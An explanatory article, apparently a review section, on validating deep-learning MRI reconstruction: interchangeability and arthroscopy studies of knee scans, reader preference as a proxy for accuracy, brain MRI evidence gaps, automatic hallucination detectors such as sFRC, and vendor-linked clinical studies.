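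Lost lesions are a more likely consequence, because smoothing can remove faint abnormalities. Some researchers have tried to counter this with loss functions that give lesions extra weight. Mai and colleagues cite several examples, but none of those studies had radiologists assess the images.

In the closest experiment, Herman and colleagues trained their U-Net once on SSIM and once on mean squared error (MSE). The table shows the results with 4,000 training images. Observers would get 50% correct by guessing, and they got 94.5% correct on fully sampled images.

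| Lines kept outside the centre | SSIM after training on MSE | SSIM after training on SSIM | Disk found after training on MSE | Disk found after training on SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2nd | 0.901 | 0.917 | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Every 3rd | 0.910 | 0.922 | 79.9% | 77.6% |
| Every 4th | 0.825 | 0.857 | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Every 5th | 0.805 | 0.844 | 67.6% | 64.1% |

Training on SSIM raised the score at every setting, but the observers did slightly worse at finding the disk each time. These differences are small compared with the variation between the four observers. Artifacts that looked like anatomy appeared with both losses when the researchers skipped many lines, so such artifacts can occur without training on SSIM.

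A blurred disk in a known position is much simpler than a real lesion, and the observers were not radiologists. Unlike the leading challenge entries, the U-Net also had no step that enforced agreement with the measurements, so those entries might respond differently to a change of loss function.

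## How can AI reconstruction be validated for patients?

A direct way to test a reconstruction method is to have radiologists diagnose patients from its images and check whether their findings change. The challenge organisers judged this infeasible in 2019, but NYU Langone has since led two such studies of the knee.

### Interchangeability studies

Two radiologists often disagree about the same scan, so a difference between a report on the standard images and a report on the AI images may have nothing to do with the AI. An interchangeability study uses this ordinary disagreement as its baseline. For each type of abnormality, the researchers estimate

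D = P(both standard) − P(mixed)

where P(both standard) is the probability that two radiologists agree when both read the standard images, and P(mixed) is the probability that they agree when one of them reads the AI images instead. The researchers set a margin beforehand, and the images count as interchangeable if the whole confidence interval for D lies below it. Suppose that radiologists agree about a tear in 88% of knees when both read standard images, and in 86% when one reads the AI version. D is then 2 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, the AI images pass if the confidence interval reaches up to 4 and fail if it reaches up to 6.

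Facebook AI's *FastMRI breakthrough shows AI-accelerated MRIs interchangeable with traditional MRIs* (2020) describes the earlier of the two studies. Six radiologists read knee scans from 108 patients twice, once as standard images and once as images that a network had reconstructed from about a quarter of the k-space data. They did not know which was which, and the readings were at least a month apart so that they were less likely to remember the scans. They recorded meniscal tears, ligament damage and cartilage defects in a structured report, and their findings did not differ significantly between the two types of image. The developers had trained the network to maximise SSIM, so training on that score does not in itself make images useless for diagnosis.

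Karaś, Mulawa and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion-Specific Clinical Validation of Deep-Learning-Accelerated Knee MRI*, reviewed 22 clinical studies and reported that their own study met a 5% margin. The undersampling was retrospective, so the 4-to-6-minute scan time was only a projection.

The study could not establish Facebook AI's conclusion that the AI "didn't miss or add anything", because it compared radiologists' reports. A false vessel that nobody thought worth reporting would not have shown up in that comparison, nor would a faint lesion that the readers overlooked in both sets of images.

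Patricia Johnson and colleagues at NYU Langone then tested prospective undersampling in *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023). They scanned 170 patients referred for a knee MRI, first with a conventional protocol at twofold acceleration and then with an AI reconstruction protocol at fourfold. According to Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times*, the average scan took 9 minutes 56 seconds with the conventional protocol and 5 minutes 33 seconds with AI, a reduction of 44%.

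Six radiologists used a four-point scale to grade how likely each abnormality was. They found 615 abnormalities in 19 categories, including tears of the medial (inner) meniscus in 64 patients and damage to the kneecap cartilage in 85. Karaś and colleagues report that the AI images met a 5% margin across the major structures of the knee. This result is stronger than the 2020 result because the scanner actually skipped the lines. A shorter scan also gives the patient less time to move, and deleting lines afterwards cannot reproduce that advantage.

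### Checking the scans against surgery

Neither study had an independent record of what was wrong with each knee. If a tear is missing from both the standard scan and the AI scan, the readers agree, and this counts in favour of the AI. Other researchers have therefore compared accelerated scans with arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the joint with a small camera. This lets them calculate sensitivity, the share of real injuries that the readers found, and specificity, the share of uninjured structures that they correctly called normal.

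One arthroscopy study covered 1,055 patients, each scanned with one of three protocols lasting 9:56, 6:20 or 4:49 minutes. The researchers tested whether the two faster protocols were non-inferior to the slowest, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin. The table combines the study's results with those of smaller studies in adults, as Karaś and colleagues report them.

| Structure | Accuracy in the smaller studies | Were the faster protocols non-inferior in the 1,055 patients? |
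|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament | Sensitivity 95–100%, specificity 99–100% | Yes |
| Medial meniscus | Sensitivity 90–91%, specificity 95–97% | For sensitivity but not specificity |
| Lateral meniscus | Sensitivity 71–76%, specificity about 94–100% | For specificity but not sensitivity |
| Cartilage | Sensitivity 50–65% in one study | Not tested |

Failing to show non-inferiority does not prove that the faster scans were worse. Sensitivity for tears of the lateral (outer) meniscus was also low with the slowest protocol. The protocols came into use one after another, so the three groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

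*Deep Learning Superresolution for Simultaneous Multislice Parallel Imaging* (2025), which also used arthroscopy, reports that the AI images contained no hallucinations and did not wrongly omit abnormalities. The study compared AI and conventional images at the same fourfold acceleration, so it tested the software rather than the effect of a faster scan.

Surgical findings are a better reference than another scan, but only some patients have surgery. If a tear is missing from an AI image and the doctor decides against an operation as a result, a study that compares images with surgical findings will not include that patient.

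### Why radiologists' preferences are not enough

All six readers in the 2020 study rated the AI images better overall than the standard ones, and the average rating in 2023 was also higher for the AI images. The studies did not use these ratings to decide whether the images were interchangeable, but the ratings could be mistaken for further evidence of safety.

Readers rate qualities such as noise, sharpness and artifacts, but a false vessel can be sharp and free of noise. If a network replaces an uncertain patch of tissue with clean, typical anatomy, the image looks better, and a reader without the reference image has no reason to rate it lower. Reader preference, like SSIM, is therefore a proxy for accuracy.

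The NYU team also found that it could change readers' impressions of the images without adding information about the patient. In *Patricia Johnson on Deep Learning MRI Aesthetics and Building Confidence*, an interview published by NYU's imaging research centre, CAI2R, Johnson says radiologists at first complained that the AI images looked too smooth. The researchers added a little noise, after which readers often could not tell AI images from conventional ones. In the 2020 study, five of the six readers could not. Facebook AI writes that the noise made the images seem sharper, and that the developers designed it not to obscure diagnostic detail.

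Johnson argues that this is more than a matter of taste, because radiologists worry that an overly smooth image may be missing details. But that worry is sometimes justified, and adding noise hides the smoothness that prompts it without restoring the details.

Developers could also optimise reconstruction networks directly for radiologists' preferences. Mai and colleagues describe networks that learned to predict how radiologists would rank artificially damaged images. The networks were correct 75% to 79% of the time, while the radiologists agreed with one another only about 62% of the time. A reconstruction network trained to score well on such a predictor might learn to make attractive images whether or not they were accurate.

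### Rare findings, other scanners and faster scans

An interchangeability study can miss a serious fault that affects few patients. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 4% of patients and the AI erases it every time. Agreement about that abnormality can fall by at most 4 percentage points, which is within a 5-point margin. The AI might still fail a small study because the confidence interval would be wide, but it could pass a large one. If a fault affects one patient in 200, there is a 43% chance that a study of 170 patients will include no one affected.

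A learned prior is also least reliable on rare findings. Johnson expects the network to do worse on abnormalities that are poorly represented in its training data. For example, the data included no knees containing metal, and Johnson would probably use conventional reconstruction for such patients. The 2019 finalists did well on the one case with a metal implant, but one case is weak evidence.

Both NYU studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners. In *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested commercial software on three 3-tesla scanners. Karaś and colleagues identify these as Philips, GE and Siemens machines. Results were similar across the three and scans were about 41% shorter, but only 15 people had a scan on each machine, and the reference diagnosis relied partly on MRI.

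The evidence is more mixed at higher accelerations. *Diagnostic interchangeability of deep convolutional neural networks reconstructed knee MR images* (2020) found that knee images with sixfold acceleration were interchangeable with images from full scans. Karaś and colleagues note that the study covered only 40 patients, simulated the acceleration and used a margin of 10%. When other researchers scanned 71 patients at several speeds instead of simulating the acceleration, readers detected fewer ligament tears and subtle lesions at sixfold acceleration than at twofold or fourfold. Johnson thinks tenfold acceleration collects too little data to diagnose a small meniscal tear but might be practical for screening or for larger abnormalities.

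### What brain studies measure

Results for knee scans may not hold for brain scans, where reconstructions in the 2020 challenge contained false vessels and grooves. In August 2026, Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and related methods. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a fidelity metric, such as SSIM, and a reader assessment on the same data. None reported how closely rankings by such a metric matched radiologists' diagnostic assessments.

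The counts are lower bounds because the reviewers took most of their labels from titles, abstracts and keywords. They did not measure how reliably they assigned those labels. They recorded a fidelity metric in only 84 of the 263 studies, which they admit is implausibly low for this field. A study that had readers but mentioned SSIM only in its results section would not be among the 18, so the true number is probably higher.

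Suitable patients were also scarce. The studies named eleven public datasets, none of which was designed to cover acute stroke or haemorrhage (bleeding in the brain). fastMRI+, a collection of expert labels for the fastMRI images, has 30 categories of brain abnormality but none for haemorrhage. It labels some small infarcts but does not distinguish new ones from old. Public stroke collections contain finished images without raw k-space data, so researchers cannot use them to test reconstruction realistically.

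In one hospital study, two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain protocol with a ten-minute one in 66 emergency patients and inpatients, and they agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the remaining patient, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was less visible on the fast scan. The researchers attributed this partly to image quality and partly to the position of the slices, which were also thicker on the fast scan. The AI may therefore have had little to do with it, and one case can't show how often such losses occur.

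Mai and colleagues set out five requirements for evaluating safety:

- Researchers should report a measure of specific regions or diagnostic tasks alongside any score for the whole image.
- Anyone who claims that a metric reflects diagnostic quality should compare it with readers' assessments of the same data.
- The evaluation should still work when there is no clean reference image, for example because the patient moved.
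- Researchers should treat performance on different scanners and protocols as a main result, not as a caveat.
- The evaluation should look for hallucinations in the image itself, not just check that it agrees with the measurements.

Most of these also depend on datasets that contain the relevant abnormalities. The reviewers think this is why urging researchers to run more reader studies has not worked. Engineers have raw data but few acute cases, while hospitals have the patients but usually cannot get the raw data from their scanners. Only 13 of the 263 studies both released code and used readers.

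### An automatic detector

Reader studies are slow, so some researchers have looked for ways to find hallucinations automatically. Four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, propose the scanning Fourier ring correlation. The method is their own work and not FDA policy. It compares a reconstruction with its reference image as follows:

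1. Take a small square from the reconstruction and the same square from the reference. For MRI, the researchers used 48 by 48 pixels.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to both squares and group the spatial frequencies into rings, from coarse patterns to fine ones.
3. Calculate how well the two squares match in each ring q:

   FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier values of the two squares, the star marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers one ring. A value of 1 means a perfect match.
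4. Find the frequency at which the correlation first drops below a threshold, which was 0.75 for MRI.
5. Flag the square if that frequency is below a second threshold. For the U-Net this was 0.16 cycles per pixel, or a pattern that repeats about every six pixels.
6. Move to the next square and repeat.

The comparison is local, so correct anatomy elsewhere cannot hide an error as it can in an average SSIM. Dividing the image into frequencies also helps. Even good reconstructions differ from the reference in their finest detail, which is mostly noise, and nearly all get the coarse shapes right. The researchers therefore expect a hallucination to appear as a mismatch at middle frequencies.

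Users need examples of known hallucinations to choose the second threshold, which they set just above the highest frequency at which the correlation dropped in any example. For the MRI test, the researchers tuned the settings on one image to best match a map from the method of Bhadra and colleagues. They then tested 196 squares from four other images.

| Reconstruction | Average SSIM | Squares flagged |
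|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform, nearly all data | 0.96 | 2 (1%) |
| Inverse Fourier transform, half the data | 0.95 | 22 (11%) |
| Inverse Fourier transform, a third of the data | 0.92 | 60 (31%) |
| U-Net, a third of the data | 0.93 | 43 (22%) |
| Total variation (no AI), a third of the data | 0.93 | 42 (21%) |

The U-Net's SSIM was only slightly lower than the nearly complete scan's, but the detector flagged about 20 times as many squares in its images. A medical officer helped the researchers review the flagged squares and found that nearly all contained some anomaly, such as thickened grey matter or a missing groove. The conventional method had almost as many flagged squares, so the result does not show that AI is worse. Both methods did better than a plain inverse Fourier transform of the same data.

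The detector also flags ordinary aliasing and blur, so someone has to look at each flagged square to tell whether it shows a hallucination. It missed some errors, including a distorted groove in the U-Net's image and, in the conventional image, the loss of a nerve tract near one of the brain's ventricles. The researchers did not calculate what share of all errors it found, and four images would be too few for a reliable estimate. The test also simulated a single coil and used a network trained on scans of adults to reconstruct scans from a study of children.

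Like SSIM, the detector needs a reference image, so developers can use it to compare networks before release, but a hospital cannot use it to check an individual fast scan.

*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric. The method puts a range around each small texture in a network's output and uses calibration images with known answers to adjust the ranges until they contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The score measures how far the truth falls outside these ranges. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same population as the calibration images, so it offers little protection for a rare disease. Li and colleagues tested the method on astronomical images and ordinary photographs, not on MRI.

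### Products already in use

Hospitals already use AI reconstruction, although these problems remain unsolved. Kc and colleagues write that FDA authorisations of AI software for reconstructing or processing medical images have grown by about 25% a year since 2018. Regulators ask manufacturers for evidence that suits a product's intended use. Mai and colleagues discuss guidance and laws from North America, Britain and the European Union, and note that none of them names a particular image-quality metric. They argue that an average fidelity score cannot support a claim that a product preserves small lesions, but no regulator has endorsed this view.

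Manufacturers' employees are often among the authors of the clinical studies, and these studies vary in what they measure:

- Sim, Yap and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, had two radiologists compare the quality of standard and accelerated shoulder scans from 49 people. The authors include staff of AIRS Medical, which won all three tracks of the 2020 challenge.
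- Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, had three readers rate the appearance of 150 knee examinations, half of them with AI. One author works for Siemens Healthineers.
- Husain, Belmustakov and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Knee MRI with Conventional Sequences*, looked at diagnosis as well as image quality with a product called SubtleMR. One author works for its maker, Subtle Medical.
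- Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective study assessing the validity of accelerated 2D Fast Spin Echo*, checked cartilage findings against arthroscopy. One author works for GE Healthcare. Karaś and colleagues report that 39 patients had this check, and that AI reconstruction significantly improved accuracy for only one reader.

A company involved in a study benefits from a favourable result, though its involvement does not make the result wrong. Ratings of how images look are also weak evidence that reconstruction preserves lesions. Mai and colleagues also describe a large trial of an FDA-cleared product at several hospitals. Some of the trial's authors were affiliated with the vendor. The trial found that the software made lesions easier to see, but it tested only one type of brain scan, and the software enhanced finished images instead of reconstructing them from k-space.

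Independent researchers cannot easily validate AI reconstruction because they cannot rerun it without the raw data from commercial scanners. Hospitals can still compare radiologists' reports with what surgeons later find. Karaś and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate its own combination of scanner, protocol and type of lesion, and check in particular for missed lateral meniscus tears.
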